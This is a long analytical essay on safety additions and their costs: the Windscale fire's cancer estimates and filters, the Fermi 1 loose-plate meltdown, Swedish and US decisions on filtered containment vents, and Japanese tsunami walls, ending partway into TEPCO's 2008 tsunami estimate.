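### Counting the harm

BBC News gives an estimate of about 240 cancers from the fire, a figure from the 2007 reassessment. A news report reposted by La Gazette Nucléaire describes this as an increase from about 200, and the encyclopaedia article *Windscale fire* gives 190. Physics Today's *Windscale radiation leak twice as dangerous than previously thought* (2007) reported the change as several dozen extra cases.

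Researchers estimate these cancers by adding up the doses of everyone the cloud reached and multiplying the total by an assumed risk per unit of dose, rather than by counting patients. McNally and colleagues describe a total thyroid dose of 26,000 person-grays across Europe, from which an earlier study tentatively predicted about 60 thyroid cancers. The method predicts the same number of cancers whether a million people receive one milligray each or a thousand people receive a thousand milligrays each. It is uncertain whether doses as small as one milligray cause cancer at all, and a few hundred extra cases over several decades would not be detectable among the millions that occur anyway.

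An effect should have been easier to see in Cumbria, where the doses were highest. The same method predicts about eight thyroid cancers there, mostly in people who were young children in 1957. McNally and colleagues used birth records to identify children born from 1950 to 1958 and searched the national cancer registers for them from 1981 to 2020. They found five thyroid cancers among 4,709 births in the two most contaminated areas, compared with about seven expected at the rate in the rest of Cumbria. The most contaminated area had no cases, but it had only 643 births.

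With numbers this small, the true rate in the contaminated areas could have been as much as 56 per cent above the rate elsewhere, or about four extra cases, so the result rules out a large effect but not a small one. Some of the children had moved house before the fire, which would make any difference harder to detect. An earlier study, which Devanney summarises, found slightly more thyroid cancer among Cumbrians who were under 20 in 1957 than in the rest of England, but found a similar excess in people born after the iodine had gone.

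The men who fought the fire received higher doses of external radiation than the public. Fourteen workers exceeded the normal limit for a 13-week period but stayed below the emergency limit. In *Mortality and cancer registration experience of the Sellafield workers*, McGeoghegan, Whaley and colleagues report a 50-year follow-up of 470 men who had fought the fire or worked on the clean-up. The men's death rate from circulatory disease was higher than the national average but not significantly higher than that of other people in north-west England, so the fire is unlikely to explain the excess.

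### Would northern England have become a wasteland?

BBC News wrote that the filters "arguably saved much of northern England from becoming a nuclear wasteland". Christopher Cockcroft made the narrower claim that without the filters, he thought, a considerable part of Cumbria and the Lake District would have been out of bounds, at least for farming and perhaps for people.

The 1957 measurements can test both claims. Iodine can be set aside, because the filters hardly affected it and it was gone within months, which leaves the longer-lived isotopes that travel on dust. The most generous assumption for the filters is that, without them, levels of all these isotopes, including caesium, would have been 20 times higher.

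In late October 1957, milk from Seascale, the village next to the works, contained about 16 nanocuries of caesium-137 per litre. Twenty times that is 320, roughly twice the emergency limit of 150 that the Medical Research Council set two years later. By the time the authorities lifted the milk ban, the highest level was about 4 nanocuries, and twenty times that, 80, would have been within the limit. Strontium-90 in milk from the nearest farm rose from 44 to as much as 115 picocuries per gram of calcium after the fire. If the increase had been 20 times as large, the level would have reached about 1,460, below the emergency limit of 2,000.

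The land would also have remained habitable. The highest level of caesium-137 on grass was about 0.25 microcuries per square metre, or 0.25 curies per square kilometre. Twenty times that is 5, and doubling to allow for caesium in the soil gives 10. After Chernobyl, Soviet law required people to leave land with more than 15 curies per square kilometre and gave them the right to leave above 5. On these figures, some places near the works might have qualified for voluntary resettlement, but northern England as a whole would have been far below that threshold. Chernobyl released more than two million curies of caesium-137, while the burning channels at Windscale probably contained about 8,000.

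Without the filters, the milk ban would probably have lasted longer and covered more farms, and land close to the works might have needed restrictions for years. Uranium and plutonium dust would have added to the contamination there. The harm would have been serious, but it would not have turned the area into a wasteland.

Without the filters, more people might also have developed cancer. Suppose iodine accounts for 80 of the estimated 240 cases, and the other 160 come from polonium, caesium and other material that the filters could partly catch. The filters would then have prevented 160 cases if they stopped half of that material, and about 3,000 if they stopped 95 per cent. The range is wide because nobody has established how much of the polonium the filters caught, and all these figures depend on the assumption that very small doses cause cancer.

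The wasteland claim would be more plausible for a larger fire. Only about 4 per cent of the channels burned in 1957, and the managers feared that the fire would spread to the rest. A fire in the whole core could have involved about 20 times as much fuel, and the filters would have prevented far more harm if they had still worked. But they would also have been exposed to much more heat and smoke, and perhaps a hydrogen explosion.

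## Fermi 1, 1966: a late safety addition that caused an accident

The Windscale filters could fail to help in a fire, but they were unlikely to start one. A safety addition did cause an accident at Fermi 1, a reactor at the Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant in Michigan, about 30 miles from Detroit. On 5 October 1966 a loose metal plate cut off the coolant to part of the reactor, and some of the fuel melted. Designers had added the plate as a precaution in case the fuel ever melted.

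Fermi 1 was a breeder reactor, meant to produce more nuclear fuel than it used. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which carries heat well and slows neutrons much less than water does. The reactor first ran in August 1963 and produced less than one megawatt of heat for more than two years. The operators then raised the power in steps, reaching 100 megawatts in July 1966, half of what their licence allowed.

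### What the plates were for

Three pipes carried sodium into a chamber at the bottom of the reactor vessel. Vertical panels turned the flow upward, through holes in the base of the core and into the fuel assemblies, which were bundles of fuel pins inside metal tubes.

Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, describes how the designers came to add the plates. As the design neared completion, "someone" pointed out that melted fuel would run down onto the panels and might collect there. Enough uranium and plutonium in one place could restart the chain reaction under the core. The designers therefore added a cone with six sloping faces, which would guide the sodium upward in normal operation and spread out any melted fuel. They covered the faces with plates of zirconium, which has a higher melting point than stainless steel.

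The plates were triangular and about a millimetre thick. Three zirconium screws held each plate to the cone, one at the top and one at each bottom corner, according to Costello (1968), in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, a series of monthly reports by the company that developed the reactor. Small welds locked the screws in place.

The nuclear engineer Touran (2022) dates the plates to 1959. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof* puts them towards the end of construction. They were late compared with the rest of the design, but if Touran is right, the builders still had four years to test them before the reactor first ran.

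It is unclear who asked for the plates. An obvious candidate is the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert panel that advised the US Atomic Energy Commission on reactor safety. The committee's *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) places a review of the design in June 1962, three years after Touran's date, but the committee had also looked at the project in the 1950s and could have asked for the plates then. The dates alone are no evidence that it did.

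It is also uncertain whether the approved drawings showed the plates. Staff found a piece of crumpled metal in the vessel in September 1967 but took until late January to identify it, even tentatively, as one of the plates. Incomplete drawings could explain the delay, but so could the difficulty of examining battered metal through a long viewing tube and the failed attempts to take a sample.

### How a loose plate melted the fuel

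Warning signs appeared months before the accident. In June 1966 the sodium leaving one assembly was 20 to 25 per cent hotter than that leaving the others. In August, during a 60-hour run at half power, the difference was 40 to 47 per cent. The operators suspected their thermometers and moved four assemblies to new positions to find out whether the fault lay in the instruments or the fuel.

They restarted the reactor on 4 October. By the middle of the next afternoon it had reached about 15 per cent of its licensed power, and some temperatures were still too high. The operators had withdrawn the control rods further than they expected that power to require. Lochbaum writes that investigators later attributed the extra withdrawal to fuel that had already melted out of position. At 3.09 p.m. radiation alarms went off, and the operators shut the reactor down.

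The flowing sodium had carried a plate up against the base of the core, where it covered the holes that fed several assemblies. The pressure of the sodium then held it there, more firmly the harder the pumps pushed. The holes were about 41 millimetres wide, and the pressure below them was about one and a half atmospheres higher than above the fuel. On a completely covered hole, that difference produces a force of about 200 newtons, the weight of 20 kilograms.

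For a given amount of heat, the rise in the coolant's temperature is inversely proportional to the flow. If a share b of the flow is blocked, the rise is multiplied by

1 ÷ (1 − b)

Suppose sodium entered an assembly at 260 degrees Celsius and normally warmed by 40 degrees. With 90 per cent of the flow blocked, it would warm by 400 degrees and leave at 660, still liquid. With 95 per cent blocked, it would have to warm by 800 degrees, to 1,060, but it would boil at about 880, and sodium vapour removes much less heat than the liquid. The fuel could therefore survive a large blockage at low power, but not an almost complete one. Costello cites a study that found melting required a blockage of 95 per cent in one assembly and 96 per cent in the other.

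### Damage and containment

Two assemblies partly melted. A neighbouring assembly also lost much of its coolant, as Costello reports, and three others nearby were bent.

The containment, a protective layer further out than the one that had caused the accident, kept the radioactivity in. Radiation monitors in the ventilation ducts automatically closed dampers that sealed off the route to the outside air. Melito (2006), in *October 5, 1966*, writes that the iodine-131 stayed inside the secondary containment. Michigan News Source, citing the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports no elevated release and no injuries. The accident was a mild test of the containment, because only a small part of the core had melted and the vessel was intact.

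### Two years to find the cause

Sodium is opaque and burns in air, so the staff could not open the vessel and look. According to HyperPhysics' *Fermi I Breeder Reactor*, they needed about a month to narrow the damage to six assemblies. By January 1967 they knew that four were damaged and that two of those were stuck together. They did not get the assemblies out until May. During an earlier check of the sodium flow, they had heard a clapping noise that a loose plate could have made.

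Workers drained the vessel in August 1967 and saw the metal plate at the bottom on 11 September. Newspapers had blamed a beer can left behind by the builders. To retrieve the plate, workers cut a hole in a coolant pipe about 11 metres from the chamber and passed a gripping tool through it, while others worked a second tool from above the reactor. When the plate slipped out of reach, they knocked it back into position without seeing it, because the lamp had failed. They pulled it out on 22 March 1968, according to Costello. It had faint circular scratches, which suggested that the coolant flow had pressed it against the holes.

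The engineers then tested whether this plate could have blocked enough coolant to melt the fuel. They adapted a test loop to pump liquid through a 12-hole copy of the core's base and held the plate against the underside. At most, it blocked 92 per cent of the flow through one hole and 30 per cent through the next, which was not enough to melt two assemblies. A somewhat flattened copy of the plate blocked 97 per cent of the flow through both holes. The engineers decided that the real plate had probably been flatter during the accident and accepted it as the likely cause.

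In November 1968, more than two years after the accident, the engineers drained the vessel again and found that a second plate had come off. This plate had a broad flat surface, and a later report in the series, Costello (1969), calls it a more likely cause than the first. That identification was also uncertain, because nobody knew when the second plate had come loose, and a thorough inspection earlier that year had not found it.

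All three screws were still in place at each of the two empty spots on the cone, so the thin metal had probably torn around them. The other four plates were attached so firmly that workers had to melt the screw heads and then prise the plates off.

### A fault in the fastening, or in the idea?

The plates changed what could go wrong in the reactor. Without them, these pieces of metal would not have been in the sodium to come loose. The political scientist Scott Sagan has made a general argument that extra safeguards can add dangers of their own, and Fermi 1 is a clear physical example. The cost test from Windscale can include this danger as a separate term. Let q be the chance that the added layer itself causes an accident, and M the loss from that accident. The layer is then worth fitting when

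p × L × r > C + q × M

Suppose, with invented figures, that the core had one chance in 1,000 of melting completely during the reactor's life, that a restarted chain reaction would then do $500 million of damage, and that the plates would prevent half of it. The plates would prevent an expected $250,000 of damage, so if they cost $20,000, their net benefit would be $230,000. But if a loose plate would do $10 million of damage, the plates are not worth installing once the chance of that accident exceeds 2.3 per cent. With six plates, a 0.4 per cent chance of each one coming loose and blocking the fuel is enough to exceed that limit. Designers who considered only a complete meltdown would have missed this risk.

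Designers are especially likely to miss a safety part's side effects when they add the part late, because they have already worked out the flow, the pressures and the fuel for a reactor without it. They check the new part against the reason for adding it, in this case whether it would survive contact with melted fuel, and may not recheck everything else it could affect. The plates would be useful only after a meltdown, but the sodium pulled at them whenever the pumps ran. The 1968 blockage test needed little more than a pump, a tank and a plate with holes in it, so the designers could have run a similar test in 1959.

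Lochbaum blames the review, which he argues could have prevented the accident by asking what would happen if a plate broke loose. He adds that if the designers had a good reason for the cone, they could have made it sturdier. On this view, adding protection was reasonable, but the designers did it badly. The operators' later work supports him on the fastening. In 1968 they considered keeping the remaining plates, and showed that a tool driven by an explosive charge could nail zirconium securely to steel. They dropped this option because their methods for removing the plates were going well.

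Lochbaum also takes the removal as a strong sign that the cone had never been needed. (He says that workers removed the whole cone, but the operators' reports describe removing only the plates.) That inference goes too far, because after the accident the owners knew that the plates could come loose, which was a sensible reason to remove them even if melted fuel collecting under the core was a real danger.

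The original design was also at fault, because any loose sheet of metal in the sodium could have sealed the holes under the fuel and might have done the same damage. The main repair was another late addition. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) describes "flow guards" that the owners had fitted at the inlets of all the assemblies in the high-pressure part of the core to prevent a similar accident. The committee agreed that they made the plant safer. The owners also installed new instruments to detect failing fuel and other malfunctions, and the reactor returned to service after nearly four years.

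So the evidence is against the addition as the designers built it, but not against additions in general. The reply about fastening and review is mostly right, though it makes the remedy sound easier than it is. Better screws would not have helped if the metal tore around them. Reviewers can only ask about failures they have thought of, and each added part gives them more possible failures to consider. The lateness of the addition doesn't fully explain the accident either, because the builders had years to test the plates and the operators had months of temperature readings that pointed to a blockage.

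### Before the fuel and after it

The plates were especially dangerous because they were upstream of the fuel. The sodium would carry anything that came off them towards the narrow openings that let coolant reach the fuel. A loose piece could deprive a few assemblies of coolant without much effect on the total flow. In a core of 100 equal assemblies, for example, completely blocking two would reduce the total by only about 2 per cent, which operators could easily overlook.

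Air reached the Windscale chimney filters after it had cooled the fuel, so a piece that broke off a filter would tend to go up and out of the chimney or fall to the bottom of it, well away from the front of the fuel channels. The filters could still harm the reactor by clogging, but that would reduce the air to the whole core, which operators could notice and correct. The filters in the Windscale blower houses were positioned more like the Fermi plates, since the air passed through them on its way to the fuel.

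## Filtered vents: fitted in Sweden, refused in the United States

The filtered containment vent is the closest modern equivalent of the Windscale filters, which were also downstream of the fuel. Most power reactors stand inside a containment, a strong airtight structure that the Windscale Piles lacked. If the core melts and the cooling systems have no power, steam and hydrogen can build up in the containment until it bursts. Operators can prevent this by opening a vent, but the escaping gas carries fission products. A filter on the vent line catches most of them.

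Sweden required these filters in 1981, knowing they would cost a lot relative to the risk they removed. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended them for 31 older reactors, but the commissioners turned them down.

### How water and gravel clean the gas

A wet scrubber sends the gas through nozzles near the bottom of a tank of water, where it breaks into bubbles. Steam in the bubbles condenses and carries particles into the water. As the remaining gas swirls inside each bubble, heavy particles hit the bubble's wall and the finest drift into it. Particles a few tenths of a micrometre across are the hardest to catch because they are too light to hit the wall and too heavy to drift quickly.

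In a gravel bed, the gas seeps through a mass of cool stones. Steam condenses on them, and particles settle or stick to the wet surfaces. Hydrogen does not condense, so removing the steam leaves it more concentrated and easier to ignite. *Hydrogen behaviour in the filtra filtered-vented containment system* (1981) describes Swedish experiments on this side effect.

These systems catch iodine gas better than the Windscale filters, which let most of it through. In water filters, elemental iodine dissolves, and added chemicals convert it to iodide, which stays dissolved. In gravel filters, it sticks to the wet stone. Both kinds can catch more than 99.9 per cent of airborne particles, including caesium, and more than 99 per cent of elemental iodine. Organic iodine compounds such as methyl iodide dissolve poorly, so more of them get through. Noble gases such as xenon pass through, but they do not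 settle on the land.

These filters can do better than those at Windscale partly because they handle far less gas. A reactor that produces 1,700 megawatts of heat still gives off an average of about 0.8 per cent of that during the first day after it shuts down, enough to boil about six kilograms of water a second. The Windscale chimneys carried perhaps two tons of air a second. A gravel bed still has to be huge, because warming a tonne of stone by 80 degrees condenses only about 28 kilograms of steam. Absorbing a full day's steam would take about 18,000 tonnes of gravel.

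### Barsebäck and the 99.9 per cent rule

After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a Swedish government committee proposed new measures to limit releases, starting with reactors near large towns. The nuclear inspectorate and the industry then studied filtered vents in a project called FILTRA. The first plant to need one was Barsebäck, which had two 1,700-megawatt reactors across the water from Copenhagen.

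The energy minister conceded that the risk of a large release was already "extremely small". According to the documents with the Swedish Government's *Stipulations for continued permission* (1981), he still wanted every means of reducing it, "even if they entail a considerable cost for the plant owner". He was most concerned about contaminated land. In the cost test, he accepted that p was small and C was large, but still chose the filter.

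The government made the filters a condition of Barsebäck's licence. Together, the containment and the filter had to retain at least 99.9 per cent of the core's inventory of every radioactive isotope except the noble gases, so the filter alone did not always need to be that efficient. If a tenth of the core's caesium reached the vent, for example, a filter that caught 99 per cent of that tenth would be enough.

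The rules also dealt with the kind of mistake that had melted fuel at Fermi 1. The owner had to explain how the new equipment might make the reactor less safe in other ways, and the inspectorate had to approve the design before installation. The system had to start by itself and work for about 24 hours without help. The deadline was the end of 1985, with a possible extension to September 1986. *The Filtered Venting System Under Construction at Barsebäck* (Persson, 1985) describes the work in its last months.

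The Swedish government asked for risk studies of the country's other reactors before deciding what they needed. *Risk analyses of the Ringhals plants* covers one of these studies. After the studies, the government required containment vents and set limits on releases. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, France, Germany, Switzerland and Finland also fitted filtered vents to existing reactors. In Germany people called them "Wallmann valves", after the environment minister, Walter Wallmann.

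American engineers had also worked on filtered vents. In *Design Criteria and Concepts for Vented Containment Systems*, Walling, Benjamin and Cybulskis explained that a vent mainly served to keep the containment from failing but could also filter the gas. The Swedish minister wanted to take account of the guidelines the Americans were preparing. But in 1989 the NRC concluded that severe accidents at older American boiling-water reactors were too unlikely to justify much more equipment, and encouraged the reactors' owners to install strong vents without filters.

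### The staff's calculation

The 31 American reactors have Mark I or Mark II containments, which are fairly small and rely on a pool of water to condense steam. If the pool gets too hot, the pressure rises quickly. An earlier NRC study estimated that the containment at one Mark I plant would fail in about three-quarters of accidents that damaged the core. A loss of power could both stop the core's cooling and overwhelm the containment, so these two layers of protection were not independent.

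In November 2012 the staff compared the costs and benefits of a stronger vent with and without a filter. They assumed one severe accident in every 50,000 reactor-years and an average of 25 years left on each licence. They valued each rem of radiation dose avoided at $2,000. (A rem is an older unit of dose, equal to ten millisieverts.) To allow for the lower value of future benefits, they discounted at 3 per cent a year, which makes a benefit of one dollar a year for 25 years worth

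(1 − e^(−0.03 × 25)) ÷ 0.03 = $17.60

The figures in the NRC's *Evaluation of Options* imply that a filtered vent would prevent about $3.8 billion of harm in an average accident. At one accident per 50,000 years of reactor operation, that comes to about $76,000 a year for each reactor, which is worth $1.34 million over the remaining licence. A filtered vent would cost $15 million to install and $1.1 million to run, a total of 12 times the benefit, so it failed the cost-benefit test. The table gives the staff's figures in thousands of dollars per reactor.

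| | Stronger vent, no filter | Filtered vent | Filtered vent, if accidents were ten times as frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health | 150 | 290 | 2,900 |
| Workers' health | 11 | 19 | 190 |
| Property off the site | 348 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Property on the site | 268 | 430 | 4,300 |
| Total benefit | 777 | 1,339 | 13,390 |
| Total cost | 2,027 | 16,127 | 16,127 |
| Net benefit | −1,250 | −14,788 | −2,737 |

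Accidents would have to be about 12 times as frequent as the staff estimated, or one in roughly 4,200 reactor-years, to reverse the result. The staff said a tenfold increase would make the filter marginally worthwhile, but their table shows this is true only if the value of a rem also doubles to $4,000, a change they were considering. The filter's benefits would then exceed its cost by $353,000.

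A worse release could also reverse the conclusion. In the staff's most pessimistic simulation, a largely uncontrolled release caused $33 billion of damage off the site. If every accident were like that and the filter prevented all the damage, the avoided off-site damage alone would be worth $11.6 million. Adding the higher radiation doses in the same simulation, at $4,000 a rem, would bring the benefit to about $17.7 million and justify the filter without changing the assumed accident frequency.

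The stronger vent without a filter also failed the test, though by much less. If the owners were going to install one anyway, the filter should be judged only on what it would add, which by the staff's figures was $562,000 of benefit for $14.1 million of cost. The benefit would match the cost only if accidents happened about once in 2,000 reactor-years, 25 times as often as the staff assumed.

Past accidents provide a rough check on these frequencies. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and five cores had melted in the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one core per 2,900 reactor-years, or one accident per 4,800 or so if Fukushima's three cores count as one. Both rates are far higher than the staff's, but they include a Soviet design with no comparable containment and don't reflect later improvements. At these rates, installing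 a complete filtered vent looks close to worthwhile, but adding a filter to a strong vent does not.

Lateness was not the main reason the filter failed. If the owners had included it from the start and the reactor had run for 40 years, the same yearly benefit would have been worth about $1.8 million. Running costs would have taken $1.4 million of that, leaving less than $400,000 to build the filter.

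### Why the staff recommended it anyway

The staff admitted that the numbers did not justify the filter but argued that the calculation left too much out. It assumed that only one reactor would melt at a time, although three had melted at Fukushima. The containment was also the weak point in these plants' defence in depth, and the filter would do the most to compensate for that weakness.

Managers may also wait too long to open a vent if they know it will release radioactive gas, and the staff thought a filter would make the order easier to give. Power Magazine reports that Doug True, a nuclear risk consultant, said delays in opening the vents at Fukushima had led to the hydrogen explosions. He blamed both slow decisions and stuck valves, and a filter could help only with the decisions.

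### The case for water

The industry argued that the staff had started from the wrong question. Maria Korsnick, chief nuclear officer of Constellation Energy Nuclear Group, made this argument at a hearing in January 2013 (NRC, *Briefing on Venting Systems for Mark I and II Containments*, 2013). She said that if nobody cooled the molten core, it would break through the containment and the radioactive gas would escape through the hole, bypassing the filter.

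Water could prevent this by cooling the debris. Sprays and the pool would also remove radioactive material from the gas and keep that material inside the containment. Korsnick proposed vents that would work after a meltdown, controls for opening and closing them, and more connections for portable pumps. Each plant's operator would then analyse the plant's needs and could still choose a filter.

Suppose, with invented figures, that molten fuel would break through the containment in 60 of every 100 meltdowns if nobody cooled it. A filter could help in only the other 40. If water kept the containment intact in 90 of the 100, and the pool removed 90 per cent of the radioactive material from the vented gas, water and an unfiltered vent would prevent 81 per cent of the release. Adding a filter that caught 99 per cent of what was left would raise that to just under 90 per cent. Most of the reduction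 would come from the water, and the filter would be an expensive way to add about nine percentage points.

This is a good argument for fitting the water supply first, but nobody had proposed a filter without water. The staff's calculation assumed that operators could pump about 300 gallons a minute into the containment, using equipment the plants had to have for other emergencies. So Korsnick's point about uncooled fuel did not show that a filter would be useless in the plants as they were. Her plan also relied more on operators, who would have to vent six to eight times in the first day, though she suggested automatic controls to reduce the work. In follow-up instructions, the NRC (2013) asked the staff to explain why the industry's approach covered fewer kinds of accident than the filter did.

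Preston Swafford of the Tennessee Valley Authority supported the industry's plan at the same hearing but had not ruled out a filter. His engineers had reserved space for a filter building at the Browns Ferry plant so that they could add one later without reworking the design. The builders at Windscale had to put their filters at the top of the chimneys because nobody had reserved space for them.

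### The votes in 2013 and 2015

On 19 March 2013 the commissioners ordered the 31 reactors to have vents that would work during a severe accident, but did not require filters. They also told the staff to prepare a rule on ways of filtering releases, according to a letter from the NRC (2013) to Congressman Edward Markey. Chairman Allison Macfarlane voted to order the filters, calling the vents "a prudent and appropriate safety enhancement", according to Common Dreams' *Nuclear Regulator Majority Vote Disregards Agency Staff Safety Recommendation* (2013). That release, from the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, gives the vote as 3–2, while the group's later *NRC commissioners vote down their staff recommendation* gives it as 4–1. Both name Macfarlane as the only commissioner who supported an immediate order for filters.

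Commissioner Kristine Svinicki had argued a year earlier that an American reactor would never need a filter, because too many things would have to go wrong first. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *To Filter or Not to Filter, That is the Question* replied that the same things would have to go wrong before anyone used the vent, and all five commissioners had voted to require vents. This was not quite fair in 2012, because the vents were then meant mainly to help prevent a meltdown, and gas released before a meltdown would need little filtering. The argument became much better in 2013, when the commissioners required vents that would work after the core had melted.

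The commissioners also told the staff to ask them for detailed guidance on using unquantified benefits. The recommendation for filters had depended on such benefits.

By June 2015 the staff had dropped the recommendation. Satorius (2015), in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction*, gave three main reasons. A more detailed analysis gave a lower estimate than in 2012 of how often a long loss of power would cause a meltdown. The staff had more confidence in their calculations, so they gave less weight to what remained uncertain. The owners already planned to add water as part of complying with the 2013 order, and this would protect the containment in many accidents even without a filter.

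Before comparing costs, the NRC required a "substantial" gain in safety, and the filter failed that test too. The staff judged the gain against the NRC's goals for an individual's risk of dying from an accident. The calculated cancer risk was already less than a tenth of the limit, partly because the people most exposed would have time to leave. The risk stayed within the goals even when the staff assumed that nobody left.

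These goals cover deaths but not land that people can no longer use. Evacuation lowers the risk of death, which makes a filter look less necessary, even though a filter could prevent people from losing their homes for years. Satorius acknowledged that filters would reduce both the area of uninhabitable land and the number of people needing long-term protection. He also observed that most countries requiring filters seemed to do so simply because filters would help in a severe accident. Sweden had made contaminated land its main concern, so the two governments were judging filters partly by different criteria.

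In August 2015 the commissioners voted 3–1 against asking for public comment on filters, with Jeff Baran dissenting, according to a press release from Senator Markey (Three Mile Island Alert, *Markey*, 2015). They ended the rulemaking and left the 2013 order in place. The staff later published their analysis in *Technical Basis for the Containment Protection and Release Reduction Rulemaking* (Barr, Basu and colleagues, 2018).

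### What the years since can show

The American reactors have run for nearly 400 reactor-years since the 2013 vote without a meltdown, but this is weak evidence of who was right. Even if accidents happened once in 2,000 reactor-years, often enough to justify adding the filter, the chance of seeing none in 400 would be about 82 per cent. Sweden's record is no more informative, because Barsebäck's reactors closed in 1999 and 2005 without needing their filter.

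There is better evidence about the cost of an accident. The staff's figures implied that a filtered vent would prevent about $1.7 billion of off-site property damage. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation, decontamination and waste storage after Fukushima would cost about 13.5 trillion yen, then nearly $120 billion, or about $40 billion for each reactor that melted down. At the staff's accident frequency, a filter that prevented all $40 billion of damage would be worth more than $14 million per reactor, slightly less than its cost. A real filter would prevent less because some gas would escape through leaks, and an unfiltered vent with a pool of water would prevent part of the damage anyway.

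The NRC therefore probably undervalued the filter by a wide margin, but if its estimate of accident frequency was right, the filter was still not worth the money. The commissioners should have required it if meltdowns were several times more likely than the staff believed and a filter would have prevented even half the damage seen in Japan.

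## Tsunami walls in Japan: one vindicated, one overtopped, one never built

The Fukushima accident, which prompted the American dispute over filtered vents, began with a tsunami on 11 March 2011. A magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-east Japan sent waves against hundreds of kilometres of coast, testing many defences on the same day. Critics had called the floodgate in the village of Fudai wasteful, but the village suffered little damage. In the town of Taro, the tsunami went over one of the country's most admired sea walls. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could flood its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, but had put off building a wall.

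### Fudai's floodgate

Kotaku Wamura, Fudai's mayor for ten terms, had seen people digging bodies out of the earth after the 1933 tsunami. In 1967, according to My Modern Met, his government built a 15.5-metre sea wall behind the fishing port. He then proposed a floodgate of the same height across the mouth of the river, with panels that would let the river flow out and close to block a tsunami.

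The village council accepted the idea of a gate but objected to its size, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A visionary mayor saved town in Japan* (2011). Landowners resented having to sell. Even Fukawatari, who helped oversee construction and later became mayor, wondered "whether we needed something this big". The work lasted from 1972 to 1984 and cost 3.56 billion yen. The prefecture and the central government split the cost, which probably helped Wamura because the village did not have to pay.

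China Daily's *How one Japanese village defied the tsunami* (2011) puts the gate's cost at more than $30 million in 2011 money, or about $10,000 for each of the 3,000 residents. This was a lot for a village, but tsunamis had devastated this coast in 1896 and 1933. The designers based the gate on the 1896 wave, which was 15 metres high according to Iwate Tabi's *Fudai Sluice Gate*. If the gate had a one in three chance of meeting such a wave during its life, and would then save 300 people, it would save 100 lives on average, at about $300,000 each. Few people in Fudai could have thought the chance negligible, so they argued about how high the gate should be.

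In 2011 the water reached about 20 metres at the gate's towers. Some of it flowed over, but the gate broke the main force of the wave, and the village behind it suffered little damage. One resident, who had gone to check on his boat, went missing. The tsunami destroyed the port, which lay outside the gate. The village put its fishing losses at 3.8 billion yen, according to The Day's *How one Japanese village defied the tsunami*. Fukawatari said that the gate suited a narrow valley and would not necessarily work elsewhere.

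### Taro's wall and the people behind it

Taro, further south, began building sea walls in 1934. By 2011 it had 2.3 kilometres of walls, ten metres high, and 44 evacuation routes with solar-powered lights, according to The Jakarta Post's *The towering sea wall legacy of Japan's 2011 tsunami* (2021). Other towns had treated Taro as a model since the 1960s. Worldcrunch's *Ain't No Wall That's High Enough* reports that officials from Sumatra came to study the walls after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami.

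The 2011 tsunami went over the walls and left about 180 of some 4,400 residents dead or missing. Some of them may have died because they trusted the wall. Onishi (2011), reporting for the New York Times, wrote that some residents had rushed towards it after the earthquake. A school principal told him, "We felt protected, I believe." A local fireman, however, told Worldcrunch that the wall had left him only "half reassured".

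A survey in the journal *Injury Prevention*, which the health reporter Crist summarises, provides better evidence. On average, 68 per cent of respondents had evacuated promptly, but the odds of doing so were 30 per cent lower where the local sea wall was higher than the latest forecast of the wave. That would reduce 68 per cent to about 60 per cent. The early forecasts were too low, so a ten-metre wall could look sufficient when it was not. The survey could not include people who had stayed and drowned, so the true effect may have been larger.

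For illustration, take 1,000 people and assume that a quarter of those who stay behind die if the sea reaches them. Without a wall, 320 stay and 80 die. With a wall that the sea overtops, 400 stay and 100 die. But the wall saves all 80 when a tsunami is too low to overtop it, so it reduces deaths on average unless more than four tsunamis in five are higher than the wall. Assuming that smaller waves would be just as deadly without a wall makes the wall look better than it is, while assuming that it does nothing to slow a larger wave makes it look worse. False reassurance does harm, but an effect of this size is a reason to keep practising evacuation rather than to do without walls.

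The same danger applies to the replacement defences. *After the Deluge* describes plans for 440 walls and breakwaters along the worst-hit coast. *Imagining Disasters in the Era of Climate Change* compares the new walls to the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications that the German army bypassed in 1940.

### An estimate of 15.7 metres

In July 2002 a Japanese government panel of seismologists concluded that an earthquake like the one in 1896 could happen anywhere along the deep-sea trench off the north-east coast. It put the chance within 30 years at about 20 per cent for the whole trench, and about 6 per cent for a particular stretch such as the one off Fukushima. No such earthquake had been recorded off Fukushima. TEPCO used a different method, published by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, which assumed that none would happen there. TEPCO planned for a wave of 5.7 metres, and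 the main buildings of reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground at 10 metres.

The fullest account of what followed is a Tokyo High Court judgment of June 2025, published by the Courts of Japan. Early in 2008 TEPCO was rechecking its plants against new earthquake guidelines, and its civil engineers expected to have to use the panel's assessment. A subsidiary modelled the 1896 earthquake as if it had struck off Fukushima and calculated a wave of 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site.

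On 10 June the engineers showed this result to the deputy head of the nuclear division. Because water piles up against a vertical wall, a wall alone would have to rise ten metres above the ground, but an offshore breakwater would reduce that to about three metres. That summer the deputy head decided to have the engineering society study the assessment first, which would take about three years.

The doubts about the estimate were genuine. The seismologists themselves graded their findings on location and probability C, the third of four grades. In a 2004 poll, six experts gave an average weight of 60 per cent to the view that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, and 40 per cent to the view that it could happen only where one had happened before. The TEPCO engineers who proposed the wall later testified that they had felt no urgency. They had wanted the wall mainly because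 a seismologist who would review the plant's safety supported the assessment. The outside experts TEPCO consulted did not object to the delay.

### How much cost counted

Cost was already a concern before the assessment came out. In 2002 Cabinet Office officials told the panel that the government should carefully debate such uncertain findings before anyone invested heavily because of them. The officials would have preferred that the assessment not be published at all, and the panel added a caution to the preface.

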